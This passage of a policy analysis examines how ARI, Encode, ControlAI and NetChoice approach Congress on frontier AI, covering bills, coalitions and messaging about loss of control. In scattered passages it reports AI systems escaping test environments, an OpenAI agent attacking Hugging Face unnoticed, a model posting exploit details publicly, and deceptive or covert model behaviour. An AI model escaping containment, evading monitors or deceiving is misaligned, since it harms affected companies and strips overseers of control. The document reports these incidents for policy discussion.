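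The White House adopted a much weaker system. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, let companies offer their models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* by the law firm King & Spalding. Bullock, a lawyer who writes on AI policy, noted that the National Security Agency would run the programme. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complained that the government had not made the framework public. More than two dozen groups from left and right joined the request to publish it, which ARI led with the Center for Democracy and Technology, LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

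### The August blueprint

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for legislation with three main parts. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety plans, government examiners would check that developers met them, and developers would report regularly on how far they had automated their own research.

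ARI still modeled its proposals on financial regulation. The examiners would work like the Federal Reserve staff who supervise the largest banks. The reports on automated research would resemble public companies' filings to securities regulators, due every quarter and within four business days of any major change. But ARI had changed its position on auditors. It now wrote that no healthy market for private AI verifiers existed, so the government would do all the examining at first. Private firms could take over some of the work later if the regulator certified that enough qualified ones existed.

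The threshold changed as well. It now covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The new threshold drops the revenue test and requires a developer to meet both conditions, where the May threshold required only one. A company that spent $2 billion on training but kept every run below 10^26 operations would have been covered in May and exempt in August. ARI had argued in May that spending was a better measure than computing alone. The blueprint acknowledges the problem and tells the regulator to review the computing threshold regularly, but a developer that reached the frontier with a more efficient method could stay outside the law until the next review.

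In other ways, the blueprint is tougher than the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill. Its rules apply to models that a developer uses only internally, which the Center's deployment permits would not have covered. Officials could order a developer to stop training a dangerous model, stop using it or recall it. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court to extend it. But the blueprint does not require a permit for each release, and the law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

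The blueprint leaves open whether the Commerce Department would run the whole system or Congress would divide the work among several agencies. That makes it less complete than a bill, since an interested office would still have to decide who was in charge.

### How Encode came to frontier risk

Sneha Revanur was 15 when she launched Encode, originally called Encode Justice, in July 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with a risk-scoring algorithm. The group described this as "a single-issue campaign", but after voters rejected the measure, it moved on to AI policy in general. By 2023 it had 800 young members in 30 countries, according to TIME. That summer Revanur helped organise an open letter asking congressional leaders and the White House science office to put more young people on AI oversight and advisory boards.

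Revanur described how she changed her mind in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that promotes careers in work on AI risk. She had originally worried that courts and other institutions would trust AI that was not good enough. Friends had little success persuading her that much more capable systems were coming. Then ChatGPT came out during her first year of college, and using it every day convinced her that she had been too dismissive. Her earlier worry partly overlapped with the new one, because she had already feared that society would hand over more and more authority to machines, which is close to what the Center for AI Policy called gradual disempowerment.

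Encode also gave up much of its grassroots work. Revanur said that volunteers could produce many calls to members of Congress, but that turning those calls into political results was hard. Encode now describes itself as a small advocacy team and lists ten people, seven of them in Washington.

### Deepfakes, children and whistleblowers

Encode's best-known success in Congress concerned fake sexual images. On 5 December 2024, Encode and ARI led a letter from more than 30 organisations asking House leaders to pass two bills that had already cleared the Senate. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would make it a crime to publish such images without consent and require platforms to remove them. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue. The signers included the conservative American Principles Project, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and RAINN, which supports victims of sexual violence (Encode, 2024). President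 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025. Encode says it helped, which is probably true, but the bill had so many supporters that it is hard to say how much.

Encode could also reach parents and the members of Congress who represent them through the issue of chatbots. In October 2024, after a Florida mother sued Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, the group called for companies to be more open about systems that target young users and to invest in prevention. In April 2026, it backed the CHATBOT Act, a bill from Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, that would give parents more control over their children's chatbot use. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's co-executive director, called the bill "a smart, bipartisan step forward" in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026).

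Whistleblower protection is much more closely connected to frontier risk. On 10 June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chaired the committee responsible for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. They included ARI, Encode, the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and the National Decency Coalition. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the groups argued that insiders had often warned the public before regulators did, sometimes about conduct that was dangerous but legal.

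The bill would protect an employee who reported a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, even if the employer had broken no law. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* explains that this matters because many of the most serious frontier risks are not yet illegal. An engineer who saw a model evading its monitors, for example, might have no violation to report. But a congressional aide can support the bill for the same reasons they would support any other whistleblower law, without having an opinion about such models.

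Encode also claims two smaller results on defense. One is a provision in the 2025 defense authorization law stating that AI must not compromise nuclear safeguards and that only the president may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The other is language in a Senate report directing the Pentagon's research agency to prioritize work on reliable, understandable AI. Report language is easier to get than a law, and agencies usually take it seriously, but it does not bind them as a law does.

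### How the two groups compare

| | ARI | Encode |
|---|---|---|
| Danger named first | Bias and other current harms on its priorities page, cyberattacks in the May 2026 letter, weapons in the August blueprint | Biased algorithms in 2020, bioweapons on its 2026 website, and harm to children in much of its work with Congress |
| Messenger | A former congressman and Army official, with experienced Senate staff | A young founder and her staff, often alongside parents, performers and victims' groups |
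| Legislative request | Money and authority for a testing body, then mandatory standards and examinations | Laws on deepfakes, chatbots and whistleblowers, then federal frontier rules stronger than the states' |
| Appeal to Republicans | Competition with China, chip export controls, faster permits for data centers | Parental control and children's safety |
| Appeal to Democrats | Bias, job losses and election deepfakes | Bias, corporate accountability and children's safety |
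| Mentions of loss of control | Few, usually at the end of a list | Few in its letters, more in interviews |

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) appealed to both parties partly through the people it chose. It put Republicans and libertarians on its board, and its first liaison with Congress had worked for two Democratic senators, Joe Manchin and Amy Klobuchar. ARI later added a program on defense and intelligence, which gave it a reason to visit congressional offices that cared more about defense than about AI safety. Encode relied more on partners. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that she preferred to let bereaved mothers and other affected people speak for themselves, because no single group could honestly claim to represent the public on AI.

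Both groups' documents mention loss of control near the end. ARI's priorities page covers bias, national security and American innovation before it mentions "misalignment" under its last heading, "Emerging Risks". The May 2026 letter treats cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as priorities, then lists deceptive AI, systems that escape oversight and systems that copy themselves as "additional areas of interest". In the August blueprint, "misalignment and loss of control" appears in the last of five risk categories. Encode's website lists four dangers, the last of which is AI that could "entirely escape human control".

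The order in which topics appear is an imperfect measure of their importance. All five categories in ARI's blueprint would be legally binding, and its special reporting rules apply to automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. These documents also don't record what the groups' staff told aides in private.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gave the groups a real event to cite. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter dated 31 July, asked Congress for an investigation and stronger oversight. ARI and Encode both signed, as did the Future of Life Institute, Common Cause, Black Voters Matter Fund and several climate groups. The letter describes an OpenAI system that escaped its test environment and attacked another company while OpenAI failed to notice for a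 week. It presents the incident mainly as corporate negligence arising from "decisions OpenAI made", although the incident plainly involved loss of control. That framing suits a coalition whose members distrust large technology companies for many reasons.

### The case for starting with familiar harms

The main advantage is the size of the coalition. An office that would ignore a letter from five AI safety groups may pay attention if child-safety advocates, conservatives and trade associations also sign it. The groups also get to know one another. Revanur said partners who trusted Encode were more willing to discuss a disputed line in a bill, and that such trust had helped hold together the coalition against preemption.

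Smaller requests also have a better chance of success, and one can make the next easier to pass. Revanur looks for something a few AI companies already do voluntarily, such as publishing safety plans, and tries to make it a legal duty for all of them. She thought California's ambitious 2024 safety bill, which the governor vetoed, might have asked for too much too soon. A narrower law passed in 2025 without third-party audits, but it covered some risks from models that companies use internally. Revanur said that part survived because people who understood frontier risk were in the negotiations. Illinois added audits in 2026. This is her own account of her group's work, but it shows how a modest law can include a provision that is important for addressing loss of control.

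ARI's comparisons with other industries also seem to appeal to people outside the safety movement. *Check Before Launch*, a 2026 memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way, compared frontier AI to cars, medicine and nuclear energy and called for mandatory vetting before release. Third Way may have reached this position independently of ARI, since the comparisons are obvious.

A broad agenda may also help a group survive. ARI and Encode were still operating when Mythos and the Hugging Face attack made frontier risk urgent, but the Center for AI Policy had run out of money about a year earlier.

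### The case against it

The gravest risk may be lost from the message or from the resulting policy. ARI's May letter to the White House named cyberattacks first, weapons second and loss of control among additional risks, and the executive order covered only cyberattacks. The letter probably did not cause this, because the administration was already focusing on cybersecurity and ARI was trying to broaden the administration's plans. But an official who read the letter could have thought that testing for loss of control was optional.

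Revanur similarly said that the federal government tends to respond to a crisis by focusing too much on that kind of crisis, and that alarm over Mythos had led it to neglect easy steps against biological threats. This seems right, but it is also a problem for her own strategy. If Congress learns about AI through deepfakes and chatbots, it may write good laws on those and think it has done enough.

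Qureshi (2026), who conducted the interview, asked Revanur whether such a varied coalition might settle for the lowest common denominator. Revanur agreed the concern was fair and said Encode had clear internal limits on what it would support. She said, for example, that its general counsel checks partners' child-safety bills for threats to free speech. That review may keep Encode from endorsing a bad bill, but the coalition could still leave frontier risk out of an otherwise good bill. Revanur also said it was easier to unite people against a common enemy than behind a shared proposal. By that reasoning, the coalition should be better at blocking preemption than at passing a frontier safety law.

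ARI's idea of regulatory muscle is only partly convincing. Money for CAISI pays for people who can test frontier models and look for new dangers as the models improve. When the government wanted to test such models in 2026, it already had an office that could help, although Third Way warned that the office's $15 million budget was too small. But a law against fake sexual images gives the government practice in getting platforms to remove pictures, and that practice would be of little use if a model escaped its developer's control.

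The groups may also have underestimated what members were ready to hear. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed giving the Department of Homeland Security power to order a dangerous model shut down. Their bill uses the term "loss-of-control scenario", according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, an article republished by Lieu's office. Two years earlier, the term might have drawn the blank stares that Green-Lowe remembered, so the attack may have done more than any advocate to make it acceptable.

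## How openly did advocates talk about loss of control?

In May and June 2023, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff but rarely made loss of control the main subject, which the researcher later regretted. Some advocates have since become much blunter with Congress, while others still think they would lose their audience if they talked plainly about extinction or about stopping AI development.

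### The 2023 meetings

Orpheus and hath describe how the meetings came about. The researcher first consulted between 10 and 20 people who worked on AI governance. Few people in the field had spoken to a congressional aide, and one prominent figure opposed the trip. The Center approved it, and a short mass email to technology aides drew plenty of replies. Most meetings were with legislative assistants and correspondents, and a few were with legislative directors. Aides also introduced the researcher to two members of Congress.

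The researcher would describe the Center, mention "global security risks from advanced AI", outline ideas for licensing frontier systems and then stop for questions. Partway through the trip, the Center published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed it. The researcher then began citing the statement in meetings. Some aides wanted to hear more about extinction. Others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China.

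The researcher had expected more scepticism. Some aides said they already worried about "SkyNet-like AIs". But concern seldom led to action, and aides were often relieved that somebody else was working on the problem. About one office in ten was considering its own bill or a leading role in someone else's. The researcher counted roughly four aides who cared a lot about extinction and could help move legislation.

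The researcher listed loss of control, superintelligence and self-improving AI as dangers, but without much emphasis. The researcher partly blamed this on a professional culture that discouraged frankness, but accepted that some advocates in Washington would lose influence if they said everything they believed.

In a later comment, the researcher gave a better reason to stress misalignment. Washington usually responds to a dangerous technology by developing it before an adversary does. That response fails if the developer may lose control of the technology. An aide who hears only about "security risks" could reasonably conclude that America should develop AI faster.

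This is hindsight, though. The researcher never tried the franker version on a comparable set of offices, and aides are polite to almost everyone.

### Frank about the danger, or about the remedy?

The Center for AI Policy was already open about intelligence explosions and gradual disempowerment, so the "blank stares" that Green-Lowe reported seem to have been a reaction to the idea of a pause rather than to bluntness about the risk. Talk of a pause soon ended meetings, while talk of audits brought invitations to meet more senior staff.

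Green-Lowe also told a reader that the group had not actively studied attitudes to a moratorium. He guessed that a halt by the United States alone would become politically thinkable only after months of protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) described the race with China as Congress's dominant concern about AI, which would make it especially hard to win support for such a halt.

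Staff at ControlAI, a nonprofit that first built up its lobbying in Britain, openly tell congressional offices that superintelligence could cause human extinction and ask them to support a worldwide ban on developing it. ControlAI declines to support measures that do not address extinction, such as a moratorium on data centers.

In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour explain why the group talks only about extinction risk. They argue that a prohibition on ASI would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and that only people who understand the danger of extinction will accept this. People with just a vague sense that AI is risky will, in their view, settle for half-measures. They also think persuasion is easier than it looks, because almost nobody wants to die and most of the lawmakers they meet have never heard the argument.

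A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objected that the plan treats a conflict of interests as a lack of awareness. This seems at least partly right, since a developer who expects to build superintelligence safely, or a senator who fears China more, can understand ControlAI's case and still reject it. But a ban now has supporters in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

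ControlAI's counts of its US meetings are hard to reconcile. Its chief executive (Andrea, 2026) reported in March that the group had briefed more than 90 congressional offices. On 21 April, Miotti and colleagues gave the same number of offices, added that the group had met 18 members of Congress in person, and said that about one staff member had done all of this in five months. An evaluation by lgonza and a co-author, with figures up to early May, repeats both counts but gives the period as about nine months, which would make the pace about 10 offices a month rather than 18.

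Both rates are fast for one person. ControlAI's undated US page gives a third figure, more than 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025, which counts people instead of offices. Eighteen members is about 3 percent of Congress, and Miotti and colleagues were unsure how often a larger team would meet members instead of aides.

ControlAI also gives people tools for writing to their representatives. By Andrea's count, more than 30,000 people used them to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers in the United States and Britain between December 2024 and January 2026. The later US page gives a total of more than 195,000 messages, without a separate figure for Congress.

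### Does caution make advocates look dishonest?

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the fullest argument for bluntness with officials. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he writes that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief and treat the belief accordingly. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he adds that officials respond better to direct talk of superintelligence than to substitutes such as deepfakes. He thinks an advocate who offers the substitutes will seem either confused or less than honest. This argument directly challenges groups such as Encode, although Encode's staff care about deepfakes for their own sake.

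Soares had argued about this with a friend who helped write SB 1047, California's 2024 safety bill. He had advised the drafters to name the extinction threat and ask for stronger rules. They did not, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. The friend concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law, but Soares thought the mildness was part of the problem, since people who truly expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual safety reports. He pointed to Senator Cruz and J.D. Vance, who had both attacked AI regulation as if AI were an ordinary young industry.

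One vetoed bill is too little evidence to decide between the two views, and Soares concedes that the evidence fit both. He put more weight on early reactions to his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it privately would not endorse it in public, which is a serious problem for a strategy that depends on members taking a public position. The friend also noted that bluntness might not have worked in 2023 even if it worked in 2025.

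Other safety advocates accept blunt talk with lawmakers but doubt that it moves voters. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes this case, citing a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries in which concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Advocates were talking about extinction more during that time, but this does not show that their message caused the fall. The same post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. This weakens the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms.

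### One citizen's script

*AI Safety Briefing* (Torres, 2026), a private citizen's handout from April 2026, shows how the blunt approach works in a single meeting. It opens with a definition of superintelligence and an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10 to 25 percent chance of "civilizational catastrophe". It then cites the 2023 extinction statement and its best-known signers. By the fourth page, it attributes Amodei's estimate to "the CEOs building these systems", a slip that a careful aide will notice.

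In the middle pages, Torres cites as evidence measurements by METR, an evaluation group, of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time. These grew from about three seconds of human work in 2019 to 12 hours in 2026. Torres also describes an early version of Claude Mythos that escaped a test environment and posted details of its exploit on public websites, and cites a British study that found 698 cases of deceptive or covert behaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts. Incidents like these suit a short meeting because they can be explained without theory. They show that current systems sometimes evade restrictions, but not whether a future system could do so permanently.

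Torres's companion guide for the visitor, *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, divides half an hour as follows:

- two minutes of thanks and introductions
- five minutes on who is worried
- seven on how AI works, with the line "AI is grown, not built"
- eight on solutions
- eight for questions and the request

The order comes from ControlAI's practice in Britain. García Martínez explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that a stranger who announces an extinction risk will have to prove it at once, but will get time to explain by showing a list of Nobel laureates and company heads.

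When told that AI risk "sounds like science fiction", the visitor replies that the people building the technology are giving the warning themselves, and that nuclear fission went from laboratory curiosity to Hiroshima in under seven years. This is a good answer to someone who thinks only cranks believe in the danger, but it does not show that the company heads are right. The guide's claim that the lowest expert estimate of the risk is 10 percent is weaker, since many AI researchers give lower figures.

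On China, the guide replies that everyone loses if any country builds superintelligence it cannot control. Like Green-Lowe's argument, this will not persuade an aide who expects engineers to keep such a system under control. The guide also says that the START arms treaties worked during the Cold War, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not sign the first one until July 1991, months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Its suggestion of a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have joined is more useful, because it answers the fear that America would stop alone.

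The visitor then asks the office to do three things. The first is to request a classified briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and a briefing from ControlAI. The second is to support directing the Defense and Homeland Security departments to prohibit the most dangerous capabilities. The third is to back a treaty against superintelligence, with inspectors who track AI chips. An aide can agree to the first request immediately. The second rests on the assumption that those departments already have the legal power to prohibit AI development, which an aide would want a lawyer to confirm.

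Two of the guide's factual claims do not match their sources. The guide offers lessons from "140+ congressional briefings", but García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings in Britain, 126 of them directly with parliamentarians. The guide's figure that one lawmaker in three took a public stance is also British. The mistake matters mainly to volunteers, who may think the script has a longer record in Washington than it does.

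The other claim, in the handout itself, is that 91 countries "acknowledged AI risks require international action" in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, the 91 endorsers include international organisations as well as countries, and the declaration concerns AI for economic growth and social good. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists secure and trusted systems among the declaration's seven pillars, so it does cover safety. But Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls the agreement nonbinding, and the declaration is poor evidence that governments are ready for a treaty against superintelligence.

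### The British results

The best numbers on ControlAI's method come from the evaluation by lgonza and a co-author, which covers its work with British lawmakers. The evaluators are not independent of ControlAI. They disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and that ControlAI commented on their draft.

One study compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including the People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on EU membership, and Zero Hour, which promotes a climate bill. It estimated how quickly each campaign signed up politicians or other supporters, how many staff worked on it and what advantages it had at the start, such as founders with political connections. ControlAI had none of the listed advantages. With about three staff on British lobbying, it got 125 lawmakers to sign its statement in 16 months, or about 94 a year.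 The People's Pledge got about 87 a year under more favourable conditions. Nearly half of the lawmakers who had not backed ControlAI before meeting it went on to sign.

The speed is impressive, but the evaluation's claim about efficiency is less well supported. It ranks ControlAI's 31 signers per staff member per year above Zero Hour's result. But its own table lists about 45 signers a year for Zero Hour, with one or two staff on parliamentary work, which is 22 to 45 signers per staff member. The evaluators also chose the comparison campaigns themselves, and the campaigns asked for very different commitments.

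The content of the British statement matters more than how fast lawmakers signed it. In it, they note that experts have called the risk of extinction a global priority, warn that superintelligence would compromise security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, but they do not ask for a prohibition. García Martínez recalls that aides and MPs advised early on that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The campaign proved them wrong, but with a moderate request, so its success fits the Center for AI Policy's experience better than it first appears. ControlAI raised prohibition more directly as the conversations deepened, and some MPs have since called for one.

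The result in Congress may also be different. British MPs typically have three to five staff, and members of the House of Lords often have even fewer, so ControlAI could usually speak to the lawmakers themselves. In Congress it mostly meets aides. Of the 125 signers, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures and nearly half of the rest are unelected peers, which leaves fewer than 50 members of the House of Commons. The statement also let Labour members endorse something their own government had promised. A member of Congress who backs a prohibition can't point to a similar promise, and would be asking mostly American companies to stop.

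Results in Canada are some evidence that the method can work outside Britain. One ControlAI employee with no policy background briefed 89 lawmakers there in about half a year, and parliamentary hearings followed. But Canada's Parliament is much more like Britain's than like Congress.

### How to compare the two approaches

A fair comparison would send the same team to similar offices with different messages. The team could pick 200 House offices, pair them by party, committee and past interest in AI, and randomly choose which office in each pair hears about loss of control first and which hears about cyberattacks or deepfakes first. Both would get the same request. A second trial would keep the description of the danger the same and vary the request between audits and a prohibition. Otherwise, after a bad meeting about a pause, advocates would have little way to know whether the office objected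 to the pause or to the mention of extinction.

The team would then record what each office did over the next year, such as co-sponsoring a bill, raising the subject at a hearing or making a public statement. Encouraging remarks and second meetings would not count. The test would still be weak. If 10 percent of offices acted after the milder opening and 20 percent after the blunter one, a standard statistical test on 100 offices in each group would miss the difference about half the time. Aides also talk to one another, and an incident like the Hugging Face attack could change every office's behaviour at once.

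A cheaper version would build on a count ControlAI already keeps in Britain of public declarations about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence by lawmakers it has briefed. The count had reached 21 by April 2026. If ControlAI briefed congressional offices in a random order and also counted declarations by members still waiting, it could estimate how many would have spoken up without a briefing.

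## What does NetChoice tell Congress?

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, tells Congress that existing law covers most harms from AI, and that new rules should punish people who misuse the technology instead of restricting the companies that build it. It has said almost nothing about loss of control over AI. In June 2026 it nevertheless welcomed a draft federal law that would require audits of frontier developers, apparently because the draft would also preempt state laws.

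The group began as a coalition of online businesses fighting barriers to e-commerce. NetChoice's *About Us* lists years of work on spyware, sales taxes and age verification, along with lawsuits against more than half a dozen states. Its members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. NetChoice's filings on AI carry a note that the views may not be those of every member.

NetChoice testifies before Congress, issues statements on the day of a hearing, writes letters to members and endorses bills. Carl Szabo, then its general counsel, testified about deepfakes to a House subcommittee on 12 March 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* names NetChoice among 25 backers of a plan that would let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. But NetChoice makes many of its most detailed arguments in public comments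 to federal agencies, which congressional aides can read and quote.

### Existing law

*Testimony of Carl Szabo* (2024) told the subcommittee that "hundreds of laws" already governed AI, and named about 15. A hospital's AI system has to follow medical privacy law, and a lender's has to follow credit law. Employers and landlords can't use AI to discriminate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive products, and people defamed by a deepfake can sue.

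Szabo's main example was a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. Pindrop, a voice-authentication company, traced the audio to software from ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible. He concluded that existing law and cooperation between companies and police had worked.

Szabo got some of the facts wrong. The calls went out in January 2024, not 2023. He told members that the fake Biden withdrew from the race because of ill health, but the voice urged Democrats to save their votes for November. So one of the laws he relied on, a New Hampshire ban on falsely announcing a candidate's withdrawal, did not fit the case. Existing law helped somewhat, but less than Szabo suggested. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges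 in 2025.

Szabo accepted that the law had gaps and offered two model bills to fill them. One would clarify that sexual deepfakes of real children are illegal. The other would let adults sue over sexual deepfakes distributed to coerce, harass or intimidate them. Neither would make a platform liable for what its users post, which suits NetChoice's members. The second bill also exempts any deepfake clearly labeled as not real, so a harasser could apparently escape liability by adding the word "fake". The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Encode and ARI supported, requires platforms to remove such images.

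Safety groups' stronger objection to the existing-law argument is that most of these laws apply only after someone has been harmed. That may be tolerable for a robocall, but much less so for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off. Szabo said existing law was mostly "well-equipped to prevent and remedy the highest-risk AI failures", but none of the laws he named requires a developer to test a model for loss of control before releasing it.

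Some states have since begun to regulate frontier developers directly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. American law now addresses frontier risk, but NetChoice opposed part of that change when it asked New York's governor to veto the state's law.

NetChoice argues that regulators should fill gaps sector by sector. In a March 2025 comment to the White House, *Request for Information on an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, its director of policy, Patrick Hedger, cited a bipartisan House task force that preferred adding expertise at existing agencies over creating a new one. This approach works well for a medical device, but a general-purpose model that is still inside its developer's data center does not yet belong to any sector.

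### Misuse and permissionless innovation

In the same comment, Hedger asked the government to follow two principles, permissionless innovation and regulatory humility. Permissionless innovation means that people may try new technologies by default, and society deals with any problems later. Hedger took this definition from the policy analysts Adam Thierer and Michael Wilt, and it includes an exception for cases where someone can make "a compelling case" that an invention will seriously harm society. Regulatory humility means that regulators should not try to predict every misuse. Hedger doubted that today's car industry would exist if the Ford Model T had faced all of today's car regulations.

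The exception matters here because safety groups think they have made the compelling case. Hedger did not say what evidence would be enough. Permissionless innovation also depends on early failures being small enough to learn from, as car crashes were, and the two sides disagree about whether AI failures will be.

In June 2025, NetChoice applied these ideas to a frontier AI bill when it opposed New York's RAISE Act. Hedger argued in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025) that laws should punish whoever misuses a tool. He wrote that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, or a software company liable when a criminal uses its software to type a fraudulent letter.

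The comparison leaves out other parts of car law, which require carmakers to meet safety standards before they sell a car and can make them liable if the brakes fail. The RAISE Act's main duties were of this kind. In a letter from parents, the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2025) said the largest developers would have to write and follow safety plans, test for extreme risks and report serious incidents. The version the legislature passed also barred a developer from releasing a model that its own tests had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

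Loss of control is a bigger problem for Hedger's argument, because there may be no criminal to punish. The sponsors' statement of purpose for the bill, quoted in the New York Law Journal (2025), mentions AI that could "circumvent controls imposed by developers". None of Hedger's five objections dealt with this danger. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test without any outsider misusing them.

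His complaint about vague wording was better. The bill called for developers to foresee misuse and take "reasonable" precautions, and a general-purpose model can be misused in countless ways. When courts decide whether a company in another industry acted reasonably, they can usually compare it against customs and past cases, but there are few of either for frontier developers.

More precise technical standards would help, but NetChoice had already objected when the government began to write some. In 2024 the standards agency NIST drafted advice on the misuse of powerful models, which included stopping development if a model showed significant misuse risk. In *NetChoice Comments on the Jul-2024 NIST AI Safety Paper*, the group's president, DelBianco (2024), replied that such caution would have prevented much of America's industrial growth. DelBianco reused long passages from Szabo's deepfake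 testimony and complained about labels on political advertisements, which had little to do with the NIST draft.

But DelBianco also made a good argument that voluntary standards can become binding in practice. Agencies can require contractors to comply with them, states can copy them into law, courts can treat them as the normal level of care, and insurers can insist on them. ARI's May 2026 plan for vetting models relied on federal contracts in this way. DelBianco concluded that only Congress could impose such duties. A safety group could accept that and ask him which duties Congress should impose, since he proposes little in his comment beyond targeted updates to existing law and voluntary industry initiatives.

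### Free speech

In his testimony, Szabo raised free speech mainly to argue against careless drafting. He cited an Iowa bill that would have required a disclaimer on political material made with AI, with up to 90 days in jail for leaving it out. He said the bill defined AI so broadly that it might cover software that automatically crops a photograph. His point is useful to anyone drafting a bill on deepfakes but has little bearing on frontier risk.

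NetChoice has made much broader claims to courts and agencies. NetChoice (2026) argued in comments to the FTC on 31 July 2026 that the First Amendment protects a company's choices about what its model will produce, much as it protects an editor's. It cited *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about Florida and Texas laws on social media moderation. The group had also filed briefs in the Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, which are listed in NetChoice's *Artificial Intelligence*. It supported Character.AI's request for an immediate appeal after the judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech.

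The most important claim for frontier laws concerns compelled speech, where the government forces someone to say something. In the veto letter, Hedger objected that the RAISE Act would make developers describe their plans to "reduce the risk of critical harm". He relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court found that California could not treat companies' opinions about the harms of their own websites as mere paperwork. NetChoice is still using this argument. On 13 November 2026 it sued New York over a law that makes websites display warnings written by the state (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

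Critics think NetChoice stretches the First Amendment too far. In EPIC's *What a privacy organization and Big Tech’s lead lobbying group think* (2024), a representative of the privacy group said NetChoice's position would make large technology companies practically immune from many regulations. The strength of NetChoice's argument against a frontier AI law depends on what the law requires. A requirement to publish opinions about catastrophic risk may well be vulnerable, although the California decision does not bind courts in New York. A requirement to run a test or protect a model from theft regulates what a company does, so a speech challenge should be harder to win. NetChoice would probably reply that reporting the test results still forces a company to speculate about harm. Congress could reduce this problem by asking for confidential reports, but outsiders would find those harder to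 check.

### Small companies

Szabo told the subcommittee that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would keep out new companies and concentrate power in "a few large tech giants". The complaint is surprising from an association that includes Google, Meta and Amazon, but it could be true, because a legal team costs a small company a much larger share of its budget than it costs a large one. NetChoice makes the same point about differing state laws.

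NetChoice's October 2025 comment, *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (Hedger, 2025), reported that compliance takes up 45 percent of European startups' technology costs and that nearly two-thirds of them are delaying AI plans because of uncertain regulation. Both figures come from a report by Amazon Web Services and a consultancy, and Amazon is a NetChoice member. The first figure also appears to cover compliance in general, so it shows little about what a frontier safety law would cost.

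Safety groups reply that the laws they support exempt small companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) puts the New York threshold at $100 million in spending on computing and California's main one at $500 million in annual revenue. No ordinary startup comes close to either threshold, but companies such as Google, Meta and xAI do. This seems to me to refute the small-company argument against frontier AI laws, though not the same argument against broader AI laws such as Colorado's.

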